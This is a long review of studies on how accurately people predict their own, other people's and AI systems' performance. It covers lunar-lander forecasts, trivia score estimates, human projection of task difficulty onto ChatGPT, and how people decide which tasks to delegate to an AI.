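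Extra pay might also make people watch more closely, which could raise d′ itself. An experiment could test this by paying some participants equally for correct forecasts of success and failure, and others more for correct forecasts of failure.

### Measuring perceived predictability

Kandul and colleagues asked the students how many of their 20 forecasts they thought were right. This estimate can be compared directly with the number that were right, but it doesn't show why a performer seemed hard to predict or whether the students knew which forecasts were doubtful. Asking for a probability with each forecast solves the second problem.

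Schuff and colleagues' questionnaire can help with the first. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, and the average is their score. Two statements are about whether they have seen enough of the system, two about whether it behaves consistently and for reasons they can identify, and two about whether they can predict it overall. Schuff and colleagues narrowed the list from 60 statements with the help of six experts, 25 interviews and a test on 200 people.

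In that test, people rated an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. They gave higher ratings to versions with more examples and more consistent behaviour, although neighbouring versions were often too similar to tell apart. The scale can therefore detect differences in predictability. But in the later study with restaurant reviews, the ratings had almost no correlation with how accurately people predicted what the program would do (r = 0.05). In a more flexible analysis that adjusted for trust and other factors, people who gave higher ratings did predict somewhat better. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistook this for knowledge of the program.

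The questionnaire therefore can't replace measuring accuracy, and a high score is not evidence of overconfidence unless there are forecasts to compare it with. Schuff and colleagues tested it only on simple programs, not on language models. For this comparison, researchers would also need to reword the questionnaire for human performers and check that the new version works the same way. For example, people may interpret "The system behaves in a predictable manner" differently when the system is a human pilot.

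### A stronger experiment

The missing comparison with self-prediction requires participants who sometimes succeed at the task. The Zurich students landed only 10.5% of the time, so they could have been right about almost 90% of their attempts by always predicting failure. Most of them never landed, and for those students d′ can't be calculated without a correction that would largely determine the result.

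A stronger experiment could make the game easier, with a wider landing pad and more time, and have 60 people practise in a supervised laboratory until they land about half the time. The experimenters would then pay them for good landings and record 60 attempts by each person.

About 30 AIs would play the same version of the game. Ten would learn by trial and error, as the Zurich AI did, ten by a different method, and ten by imitating recorded human landings. The experimenters would stop training each AI once it also landed about half the time.

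Two weeks later, when people have presumably forgotten most of their own landings, each participant would forecast the outcomes of 120 landings from partial recordings: 40 of their own, 40 by several other participants and 40 by several AIs. Half of each set would be successes, and the experimenters would tell participants this, so the best constant guess would be 50% for everyone. Each human recording would go to the person who flew it and to one other participant, so that people would predict their own and others' performance on exactly the same landings.

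For each recording, people would estimate the chance of success from 0 to 100%. They would get no feedback, and the same simple prize for accuracy would apply whoever was flying. Only half would see the performer's name. After each set, they would estimate how many forecasts they had got right and fill in the questionnaire. The main result would be the difference in d′, estimated with the mixed model, between forecasts about the AIs and forecasts about other people, and between forecasts about the AIs and forecasts about oneself. Brier scores would show whether people were less confident when they were more likely to be wrong.

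A shorter second part could test self-prediction in the more usual sense, before an attempt rather than from an old recording of it. It would show only the starting position and speed, and ask for the chance that the predictor, another participant and an AI would each land from there. The predictor would then fly from that start. Finally, everyone would forecast a long run of unselected landings by fully trained AIs, with failures as rare as in normal use.

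The AIs that imitate people would help explain any gap. If participants predicted these AIs as well as they predicted each other, and did worse only with the AIs that fly in their own way, that would support Kandul and colleagues' explanation that an unfamiliar style makes an AI hard to predict. If the imitators were as hard to predict as the other AIs, unfamiliar style could not be the whole explanation.

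## How well do people judge their own performance, another person's and an AI's?

Kelly and colleagues' trivia study, in which people judged themselves as well as an AI or another person, shows which performers people overrate. It provides less evidence about whose scores people estimate most accurately, but a similar experiment without an AI provides some of the missing evidence.

### Three performers and one quiz

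The questions covered art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Kelly and colleagues ran six versions of two language-model systems, UnifiedQA and GPT-3. For each topic, they picked one version that scored about as well as the strong human performers and another that scored about as well as the weak ones. Across the four topics, the strong people and the strong AIs both averaged 77.6%, or a little over 9 out of 12, while the weak people and the weak AIs both averaged 43.8%, or a little over 5.

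Workers who got no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, while those who judged another person rated that person 0.8 points above themselves. Modesty may have inflated both gaps, since underestimating one's own score makes the gap wider. But modesty can't easily explain the 2.2-point difference between them, because workers were randomly assigned to judge either an AI or a person.

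The workers who got feedback saw both their own scores and the other performer's. They changed their estimates of the other performer quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After up to 15 rounds of feedback, they still rated the strong AIs about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people, and the weak AIs about 0.2 points higher. These gaps were much smaller than among workers without feedback.

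Feedback did little to raise workers' opinions of themselves. The average worker beat the weak performers by about 3 points per set, but workers who had seen this repeatedly still gave themselves and the weak performers similar scores.

Kelly and colleagues ran the study in January 2023, so the size of these gaps is out of date. The strong AIs of the time scored only about one point higher than the average worker, and the weak ones scored three points lower. A current model would probably get far more of the questions right, so someone who expects an AI to win easily may now be correct.

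### Bias and accuracy

Kelly and colleagues report averages, which show bias, but not how far people's estimates typically were from the true score for each kind of performer. Someone whose estimates are 4 points too high half the time and 4 points too low the other half has no bias on average, but is much less accurate than someone who is always 0.6 points too high. We therefore can't tell from the study whether people judge themselves, other people or AIs most accurately.

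Anyone could work this out from the raw results, which Markelle Kelly has posted as *AI_mental_models*. The comparison with self-estimates would still be uneven, because people could remember which of their own answers were guesses.

Three of the same researchers did measure accuracy, in an experiment with human performers only. In *Differentiating Mental Models of Self and Others* (Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers, 2023), 128 online workers identified animals in photographs, choosing from four names for each photograph. After each of 16 sets of 12 photographs, they estimated their own score and that of one particular person who had done the same sets earlier. The table shows how closely the estimates followed the true scores (a correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation) and how far off they were on average.

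| Whose score | Feedback? | Correlation with true score | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Yes | 0.65 | −1.41 |
| Own | No | 0.57 | −1.54 |
| Another person's | Yes | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Another person's | No | 0.27 | −0.60 |

People were clearly better at telling their own high scores from their low ones than at telling someone else's apart, although they underestimated their own scores by about a point and a half. With feedback, they had almost no bias about the other person, but their estimates still followed that person's scores less closely than their self-estimates followed their own. Comparing bias alone would therefore wrongly suggest that people judged the other person better than themselves.

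The 32 people whose records the observers judged had also estimated their own scores when they took the test, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.53 with their actual scores. For the same performances, the correlation was 0.40 for observers with feedback and 0.27 for observers without it. The performers therefore knew more about how they had done than the observers did, though not a great deal more when the observers had feedback.

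Feedback barely changed self-estimates in Kumar and colleagues' study either. This is probably because people estimate their score by adding up how sure they felt about each answer, and learning that they did better than expected on one set doesn't make the birds in the next set more familiar. The workers' confidence ratings for each photograph closely predicted their score estimates (a correlation of about 0.8). The bonus in Kelly and colleagues' study, which rewarded only estimates of the other performer, is a less likely explanation, because Kumar and colleagues describe only a flat payment of $6 and got the same result.

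### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different mistakes, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. A student who got three quiz questions right and believes it was five has overestimated their score.
- Overplacement is thinking you did better compared with others than you did. A student who believes they came top, when half the class beat them, has overplaced themselves.
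- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, for example, such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Each has an opposite. Kelly and colleagues' workers underplaced themselves by about 3 points against the weak performers.

The three mistakes don't always occur together. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) measured all of them in people trying to recognise AI-generated videos. On average, people estimated almost exactly how many videos they had judged correctly, but they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high among the participants. Individual errors in those estimates of correct judgements were still large, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

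Overprecision is the hardest to measure. If a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a spacecraft will land or crash, being too sure of your answer is also overestimating your chance of being right, so the two mistakes can't be told apart. Asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains an AI's score out of 12 would avoid the problem, but Kelly and colleagues asked only for single numbers.

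Moore and Healy also explain why people can overestimate themselves and underplace themselves on the same quiz. In their model, people start with an expectation of how a quiz will go and then get a gut feeling about how they did. A sensible person combines them:

*estimate = expectation + weight × (gut feeling − expectation)*

A person's gut feeling about a quiz gets more weight in estimating their own score than someone else's. The feeling reflects how hard the quiz was, how well that person did on it, and error. The first two are relevant to their own score, but only the quiz's difficulty is relevant to a stranger's. If the three vary equally, the weight is two-thirds for their own score and one-third for the stranger's.

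Suppose you expected both yourself and a stranger to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it was very hard and you feel that you got 2. That feeling is an imperfect guide to your own score and a worse guide to the stranger's, so your best estimate is 3 for yourself and 4 for the stranger. If everyone really got 2, you have overestimated your own score and wrongly concluded that you did worse than others. On an easy quiz, you would underestimate your score and wrongly conclude that you did better than others. Imperfect information produces these mistakes without any vanity or modesty.

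The same reasoning helps explain the high estimates for AIs. People seem to start with higher expectations of an AI, and they may give their own experience of the quiz less weight when they judge the AI. Their estimate then stays high even after a set they found very hard.

### Do people use themselves as a guide?

Kelly and colleagues tested this with item response theory, which educational researchers use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Its basic formula is

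*chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a set has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and would get about 6 out of 12. With one more unit of ability, the chance rises to 73% and the likely score to about 9. The full model adds random noise and turns the result into a whole number from 0 to 12.

Researchers normally use true scores to estimate performers' abilities and the difficulty of questions. Kelly and colleagues also used people's estimates of those scores to infer how able someone believes a performer is and how hard they believe the questions are for it. They then compared three explanations for these beliefs.

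In the "same as me" account, people assume the performer is as able as they are and finds the same questions hard. In "me plus a difference", they still assume the same questions are hard, but they think the performer is better or worse than they are by some amount in each topic. In "unrelated to me", they form beliefs about the performer's ability and which questions the performer finds hard without considering their own ability or which questions they find hard themselves.

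Kelly and colleagues tested the accounts by fitting each one to the earlier rounds of the quiz and checking how much probability it gave to people's estimates in the next round. The table converts their results into a typical probability (a geometric mean). Spreading the probability evenly over the 13 possible scores would give each score 7.7%.

| Account | People, with feedback | AIs, with feedback | People, no feedback | AIs, no feedback |
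|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as me | 6.8% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 0.3% |
| Me plus a difference | 13.5% | 11.3% | 15.1% | 17.9% |
| Unrelated to me | 11.9% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 17.0% |

The "same as me" account fits worse than an even spread in every case, and fits very badly for AIs. For other people, "me plus a difference" fits best. Kumar and colleagues, who developed the three accounts, also found that it fitted best in their animal experiment.

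With feedback, the "unrelated to me" model fits best for AIs, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that people's views of themselves matter less when they judge an AI. But the margin is small, and without feedback the "me plus a difference" model fits slightly better for AIs too. When the researchers pooled workers with and without feedback, two other measures of fit favoured "unrelated to me" for AIs. It is therefore safer to conclude that people rely less on their views of themselves when they judge an AI than that they don't rely on them at all.

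In the raw estimates, too, workers without feedback who thought they had done badly on a set gave lower estimates for another person, but their estimates for an AI were similar however well they thought they had done. Whether that is wise depends on whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for an AI.

People again rated AIs highly compared with themselves. On questions about cities, workers with feedback believed that a strong human performer was about 16 percentage points more likely than they were to answer correctly. They believed that an equally strong AI was 27 points more likely than they were to do so.

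### Good at one thing, good at everything

People noticed that performers were better at some topics than others. Whether they were judging people or AIs, a model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than a model with one general ability. But they expected abilities across topics to be much more strongly correlated in AIs than in people, although the actual correlations were about the same.

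The weak AIs correctly answered 29% of the questions on art, 31% on cities, 52% on video games and 63% on mathematics. Workers initially expected similar scores in art, cities and video games. After the first round they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including video games and mathematics, where their estimates were already too low. In the last round their estimates still differed too little between topics. Someone who judges an AI this way will trust it too much where it is weak and too little where it is strong.

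However, the design may exaggerate the mistake. Kelly and colleagues chose a model separately for each topic, so their "AI system" could combine different models whose strengths followed those of the human performers. A single real model's abilities might be more closely linked across topics, which would have made the workers' assumption more accurate.

### Forecasting how much an AI will help

People made all the estimates described so far after attempting the questions. *The efficiency-gain illusion* includes forecasts made in advance, but in these people predicted how long a task would take, not whether the answer would be right.

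In one part of this study, 600 people read descriptions of short tasks, such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. They forecast how long they would take alone and with help. The helper was an AI for some and, for others, another participant whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. Then 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran. The rest of the 2,691 participants took part in experiments on when people choose to use AI.

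| | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

On average, people were right about how long they would take alone but far too optimistic about working with the AI. They weren't simply optimistic about any kind of help, since they expected much less from a human helper, who they thought would cut the time from 94 seconds to 83.2. Nobody did the tasks with a human helper, so it's unknown whether people predicted the effect of human help more accurately.

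The forecasters also misjudged how long a person and an AI take together, not how long the AI takes alone. People who used the AI spent about 49 seconds on their prompts and 38 seconds reading and processing the replies. Much of what the forecasters missed was therefore their own typing and reading. On the easier tasks, these steps took longer than doing the work, so people needed 70 seconds with the AI and 60 without it. The AI saved time on some of the harder tasks, including almost a minute and a half on a longer product review.

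In contrast, people correctly predicted how little effort the tasks would take with AI but overestimated the effort of doing them alone, so the results don't show that people generally judge themselves well and AI poorly. The comparison is also between group averages, so individuals may have made large errors in both directions even though the average forecast of 99 seconds was accurate.

Using the AI didn't correct the mistake. In another part of the study, some people had to do two tasks with the AI and others had to do two alone. Everyone then chose whether to use the AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with the AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. People who chose the AI took about seven seconds longer.

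People can expect to perform better just because they believe an AI is helping them. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), researchers falsely told participants that an AI was supporting them in a pointing task. Participants expected to do better with the supposed AI support than without it, but afterwards they rated their performance about the same in both cases.

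### Judging oneself when an AI shares the work

Using AI can also make it harder for people to judge how well they have done. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points (WBUR, 2026). When people work alone, they can tell from struggling with a problem that their answer may be wrong. They may lose that sign when an AI replies fluently to every problem.

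People who know their own limits also benefit more from using an AI. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. For some photographs, part of the group also saw an AI's estimate. These participants knew the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

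Caplin and colleagues measured how well calibrated each person was when working without the AI. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 20% more from the AI's help. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. This makes sense, because you need to know both how good the AI is and how good you are to decide when to follow it. But the researchers told participants roughly how good the AI was, so the experiment doesn't show how well participants would have judged this themselves.

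As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare how accurately the same people predict their own performance, another person's and an AI's. *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, on the Social Science Prediction Platform, describes a related study that the psychologist Don Moore is running. People and language models both guessed how others had answered survey questions, then estimated their own and others' scores. The study will compare the overconfidence of people and models on three measures. It would supply the missing comparison only if the "others" whose scores people estimated include the models.

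## Why do people misjudge which tasks an AI will get right?

Most people have a rough idea of which questions other people will get wrong, but they can misjudge an AI if they expect it to find the same things hard as people do. Nearly everyone can count the letters in a word, but few could pass a business-school course in operations management. An early version of ChatGPT passed such a course but miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

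In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this expectation "human projection". The trivia study found little sign of it, but its workers judged sets of 12 questions, which vary less in difficulty than single questions do. Projection is easy to see when people forecast performance on single problems.

### The projection model

Dreyfuss and Raux describe projection with a formula:

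*perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty*

Human difficulty is the percentage of people who fail a task, and λ (lambda) is how much someone projects that difficulty onto an AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If 80% of people fail a problem whose difficulty for an AI is 20 on the same scale, someone with λ = 0 perceives its difficulty for the AI as 20. Someone with λ = 1 perceives it as 80, and someone with λ = 0.5 perceives it as 50.

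The formula follows from a simple account of how people guess. They start from how hard the problem is for people, then adjust for whatever they know about the AI. How much they adjust depends on two kinds of uncertainty:

*λ = s² / (s² + h²)*

Here s is how unreliable a person's knowledge of the AI is, and h is how much they think the AI's difficulties may differ from human ones. λ is 0.5 when s and h are equal, and 0.8 when s is twice h. Projection is therefore a sensible way to guess for someone who knows little about AI, as long as they don't underestimate how much the AI's difficulties differ from human ones.

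The model also assumes that people think each performer has a single level of ability in a subject such as mathematics. Under this assumption, as in item response theory, a more able performer is more likely to succeed at every task, and every performer is less likely to succeed at harder tasks.

### Why an easy mistake does more damage

Suppose you think a performer is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong performer gets 96% of easy problems right, 80% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones, while a weak performer gets 80%, 40% and 20%. These invented figures fit that theory's logistic formula, because the strong performer's odds of success are six times the weak one's at every level of difficulty.

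You then see the performer fail an easy problem. Strong performers fail easy problems 4% of the time and weak ones 20%, so the chance that this one is strong falls from 50% to 4/(4 + 20), or 17%. Failing a hard problem would have lowered it only to 40/(40 + 80), or 33%. The last column of the table gives the resulting forecast for a medium problem.

| What you see | How often if strong | How often if weak | Chance it is strong | Forecast for a medium problem |
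|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% | 60% |
| Fails an easy problem | 4% | 20% | 17% | 47% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 80% | 33% | 53% |
| Solves an easy problem | 96% | 80% | 55% | 62% |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 20% | 75% | 70% |

Failing an easy problem is a worse sign than failing a hard one because strong performers rarely fail easy problems. They fail easy problems at 0.2 times the rate of weak performers, and hard problems at 0.5 times the rate. The argument holds only if this ratio rises with difficulty. The February 2025 version of Dreyfuss and Raux's paper states this condition backwards, with the ratio falling. Both the logistic formula and their predictions require a rising ratio, so the error doesn't affect their experiments.

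This reasoning works well for people. But suppose an AI's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard people find a problem, so that a strong AI gets 80% of all problems right and a weak one gets 40%. If the AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, the best forecast before seeing any results is 60% for every problem. Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will forecast 88% for an easy problem and 40% for a hard one.

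People will also adjust their forecasts by the wrong amount after seeing an AI succeed or fail. Any failure should lower their forecast of the AI's chance of solving a medium problem to 50%, but they will lower it to 47% if the AI failed an easy problem and 53% if it failed a hard one. They will also give too little credit for success on easy problems. After three such successes, they will forecast 65% for a medium problem, when they should forecast 76%.

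### Forecasting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test whether people do this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools. An average of about 41 online workers attempted each problem without outside help, and their results were used to measure its difficulty for humans. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 then answered each problem once. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and made mistakes at about the same rate on the easiest problems as on the hardest.

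In December 2023, 222 people estimated how likely a randomly chosen person was to have answered problems correctly, and 911 others did the same for ChatGPT. Each participant tried ten problems, which gave them a feel for the difficulty, and gave a percentage chance for each one. Participants were not told how many people had failed each problem, and neither group knew that the other existed.

Both groups predicted lower success rates on problems that more people fail. The table shows how many percentage points the predicted and actual success rates fell for each extra point of human difficulty.

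| Performer | Fall in forecasts | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Random person | 0.65 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.32 | about 0.1 |

People's actual success falls by one percentage point for each percentage-point rise in human difficulty, because difficulty is defined as the share of people who fail. The paper reports a slope of −0.001 for ChatGPT, but it scores ChatGPT's answers as 0 or 1 and records forecasts on a scale of 0 to 100. On the forecast scale, the slope is about −0.1, with a likely range of roughly −0.3 to +0.1. The forecasts therefore probably fell faster than ChatGPT's success, but the evidence for this is weaker than it would be if ChatGPT's slope were known to be exactly zero.

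Participants gave too little weight to how hard a problem is for people when they predicted other people's performance, and too much when they predicted ChatGPT's. For example, if 10% of people fail one problem and 80% fail another, people's success rate is 70 points lower on the second, but participants expected it to be only about 45 points lower. They expected ChatGPT's success rate to be about 22 points lower, when the difference was probably around 7 points and may have been zero.

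By this measure, participants' forecasts about people were further off than their forecasts about ChatGPT, yet participants predicted people's results much better than ChatGPT's. How hard people find a problem is an excellent guide to how people will do on it, so even someone who underuses it gains a lot. It was almost useless for predicting ChatGPT's results, and participants had no better guide. On average, they forecast that ChatGPT would score 80%, close to its actual 82%, but they expected too many mistakes on the hard problems and too few on the easy ones.

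The slope for ChatGPT could be shallower than the slope for people because people project only about half of human difficulty onto an AI. It could also be shallower because they project all of it but think ChatGPT is better at mathematics, since a very able performer does well even on hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux checked the second explanation by looking at the most optimistic tenth of participants who forecast people's performance. These participants' forecasts fell by 0.35 points per point of difficulty, almost the same as the forecasts for ChatGPT. The experiment therefore shows that people project, but not how large λ is.

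### Learning from a single answer

The same participants forecast how the performer would do on one more hard problem, then revised that forecast after seeing the performer's result on a different problem. As the model predicts, they revised it more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

For ChatGPT, a success on one of the hardest problems raised people's forecasts by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For human performers, these differences were about 16 and 11 points. People thus interpreted ChatGPT's results much as they did a person's, though the difficulty of a failed problem affected their forecasts less for ChatGPT.

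Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this projection irrational. A user who ignored human difficulty and kept a separate record for every kind of task would avoid these mistakes, but would need to see many more results before learning anything. Projection lets users make predictions sooner, and the accuracy of those predictions depends on how closely the tasks that are hard for the AI match the ones that are hard for people.

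### Deciding what to hand over

A wrong forecast does harm when someone uses it to decide which tasks to give an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI will tend to give it everything or nothing. If they see it beat people at hard problems, they conclude that it is more able than people and must also be better at easy ones. If they next see it do worse than people at easy problems, they settle on the single level of ability that best fits both results. That level will be either above or below the human one, so they will prefer the AI for both kinds of problem or for neither. Someone who never uses the AI gets no evidence that could change their mind.

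One experiment used two pools of TIMSS problems. People solved 78% of the easier, mostly grade-school problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best plan was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI. With ten problems from each pool, this would get about 14.4 of the 20 right, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone.

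Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, and after each one they saw whether their choice had solved the problem. Then they made a final, better-paid decision for ten problems of each kind. For half of the participants, the AI had the name Morgan and a human-like logo, and its sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others used the same AI, but the experimenters presented it as a "black box" and avoided describing it in human terms.

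Of the 59 people who worked with Morgan, 34% gave it every problem in the final decision, compared with 15% of the 58 who worked with the black box. The share who chose the best plan rose from 55% to 73%.

These groups are small and come from a second sample. A first sample, of 309 people, also gave the black box everything less often but chose the best plan no more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in the first sample misjudged which pool was harder for people, so they told the second sample which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level. This explanation fits the data, but they proposed it after seeing the first result.

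The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which would make them less likely to give it everything even if they projected just as much. But most of the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. There was also more direct evidence that the black box reduced projection. People who expected Morgan to do well on one pool tended to expect it to do well on the other, but by the end of practice this link had disappeared for the black box.

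Even with Morgan, most people found the best plan after 60 rounds of feedback. Projection made the plan harder for some of them to find, but not impossible.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People may also assume that what seems similar to them is similar to an AI. ParentData.org, a website for parents, has a chatbot called Dewey that matches each question to an answer that staff have already checked. If it picks the wrong match, the parent gets a sound answer to a different question. Someone who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

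Dreyfuss and Raux collected five pairs of such failures from real conversations. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to misunderstand the question in the way one answer did than in the way the other did. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful conversations and two failures. One group saw the more reasonable failures, and the other saw the less reasonable ones.

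Parents' forecasts of how often Dewey would answer correctly fell 80% more after unreasonable failures than after reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. At the end, they could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of articles. After unreasonable failures, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% after reasonable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) had used it.

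The effect on people's attitudes is clear, but it's less clear that they were wrong to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey's answers are usually very useful despite its odd mistakes. One strange answer therefore shouldn't make people dismiss it, but it could still be a worse sign than a reasonable one, because a system that confuses car seats with baby food may well make more mistakes than one that doesn't. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether parents judged Dewey as they would have judged a person.

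### From one question to another

TIMSS problems all test mathematics, so it is natural to expect one result to help predict the next. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people carry such conclusions across subjects. Participants forecast how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their forecast. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles, and the researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

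In a pilot study with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their forecast. That is reasonable, since a correct answer about physics is little evidence of knowledge about Japanese literature. A single answer is also much weaker evidence than a score out of 12, so this result is compatible with the trivia players' belief that an AI's abilities rise and fall together.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to pick out pairs of questions where a result on one was likely to change people's forecasts for the other, and used more and more of these pairs as the survey went on. The full set of judgements therefore greatly overstates how often people revise their forecasts. But the revisions do follow a pattern, because the model could predict from the text of the two questions when they would happen.

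This pattern can make a more capable AI perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries both may rightly use the first only for arithmetic, but wrongly trust the second with all mathematics. If the user's questions are split equally among the three subjects, the first model correctly answers every question it is given, and the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

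"Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?" used a model of how people revise their expectations of an AI after seeing its answers to predict which questions they would give to various language models. Larger language models did better on these questions when mistakes did little harm. But when mistakes were serious, larger ones such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people too confident about the rest.

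That result comes from a simulation based on the survey, not from watching people use GPT-4. The survey told participants only that the AI was a language model, so they couldn't draw on experience with a particular system. Participants also didn't judge human performers, and people may be just as overconfident about a colleague who has given a few good answers.

### Do people and AI still find different things hard?

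ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models. If the same tasks are hard for newer models and for people, projecting human difficulty onto AI will lead to good forecasts.

Studies from 2025 give mixed evidence on whether the tasks people find hard are also hard for AI. *RIDE* (2025) found that language models tend to do worse on competition mathematics problems that people rate as harder, with a correlation of −0.52 between a problem's difficulty rating and the models' average accuracy. Someone who expected those models to struggle with the same problems as people would often have been right.

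Other studies found a weaker link between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that, in most of its question sets, how hard questions were for models had little or no positive correlation with signs of how hard they are for people, such as school grade. School grade is only a rough guide to difficulty, which would weaken any correlation. But *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used American pupils' success rates on a national test, and also found mostly low correlations with the models' chances of answering correctly.

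The most recent study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Four people, who each tried a quarter of the questions without tools, got 91% right. The best models therefore now make fewer mistakes than a single person does, even on questions chosen because models had got them wrong.

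People and models still make their remaining mistakes on different kinds of questions. The table compares people's accuracy on all 315 candidate questions with the 18 models' average accuracy on those kept for the final test. Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order within each column is meaningful.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 76%, the lowest | 98%, the highest |
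| Seeing what is in a picture | 84%, the highest | 83%, the lowest |

Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' was −0.64, so the models tended to do worse on the types that people did better on. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which are among the easiest for people.

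This doesn't mean that questions that are harder for people are generally easier for AI. The test uses questions written to be simple for people, and includes only those that at least one of five models had failed at least once. It therefore leaves out the many easy questions that people and models both get right, as well as those that both get wrong. But among simple-looking questions, a user can't tell from human difficulty which ones a current model will miss. Models did no better on questions that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that three of the four had solved (93%).

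Misreading a picture caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, so it makes sense for users to double-check answers that depend on counting objects or judging directions in an image. This rule is based on the models' past errors and doesn't depend on assumptions about what people find hard.

Predicting individual mistakes is much harder. Each question in *Humanity's First Exam* belongs to a group of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and got the other three right on all six attempts. A mistake on one question is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will fail an almost identical one. Mistakes like these would surprise even someone who had stopped projecting altogether.

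AI mistakes aren't entirely random, though, because different models often fail the same version of a question. In one group of four versions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while together they made only 11 mistakes in 324 attempts at the other three. Something about that version makes it hard for AI, even if people can't see what it is. Another model's failure on a question may therefore be a better warning than a person's sense of how hard it is.

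### Looking for projection in newer studies

No one appears to have repeated Dreyfuss and Raux's forecasting experiment with a model from 2026. The closest recent study is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams, from simple chains to complex branching ones. The researchers made it get one, three or five of them wrong, always either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

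People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error and 21 cents after seeing five. Whether the tool had got easy or hard diagrams wrong made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more. People did react somewhat more strongly to those errors when a questionnaire asked how useful they expected AI to be.

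The similar bids are consistent with projection, because everyone saw the same ten tasks and those who saw the tool fail the easy ones also saw it succeed at the hard ones. Under the logistic formula, if two performers attempt the same tasks, only the number they get right affects what an observer should conclude about their ability. In the worked example above, a performer that fails an easy problem and solves a hard one has a 37.5% chance of being strong, the same as one that does the reverse. The model therefore predicts similar bids, since someone who projected fully would form the same general opinion of the tool in both cases. Dreyfuss and Raux could detect the effect of difficulty because each of their participants saw only one result.

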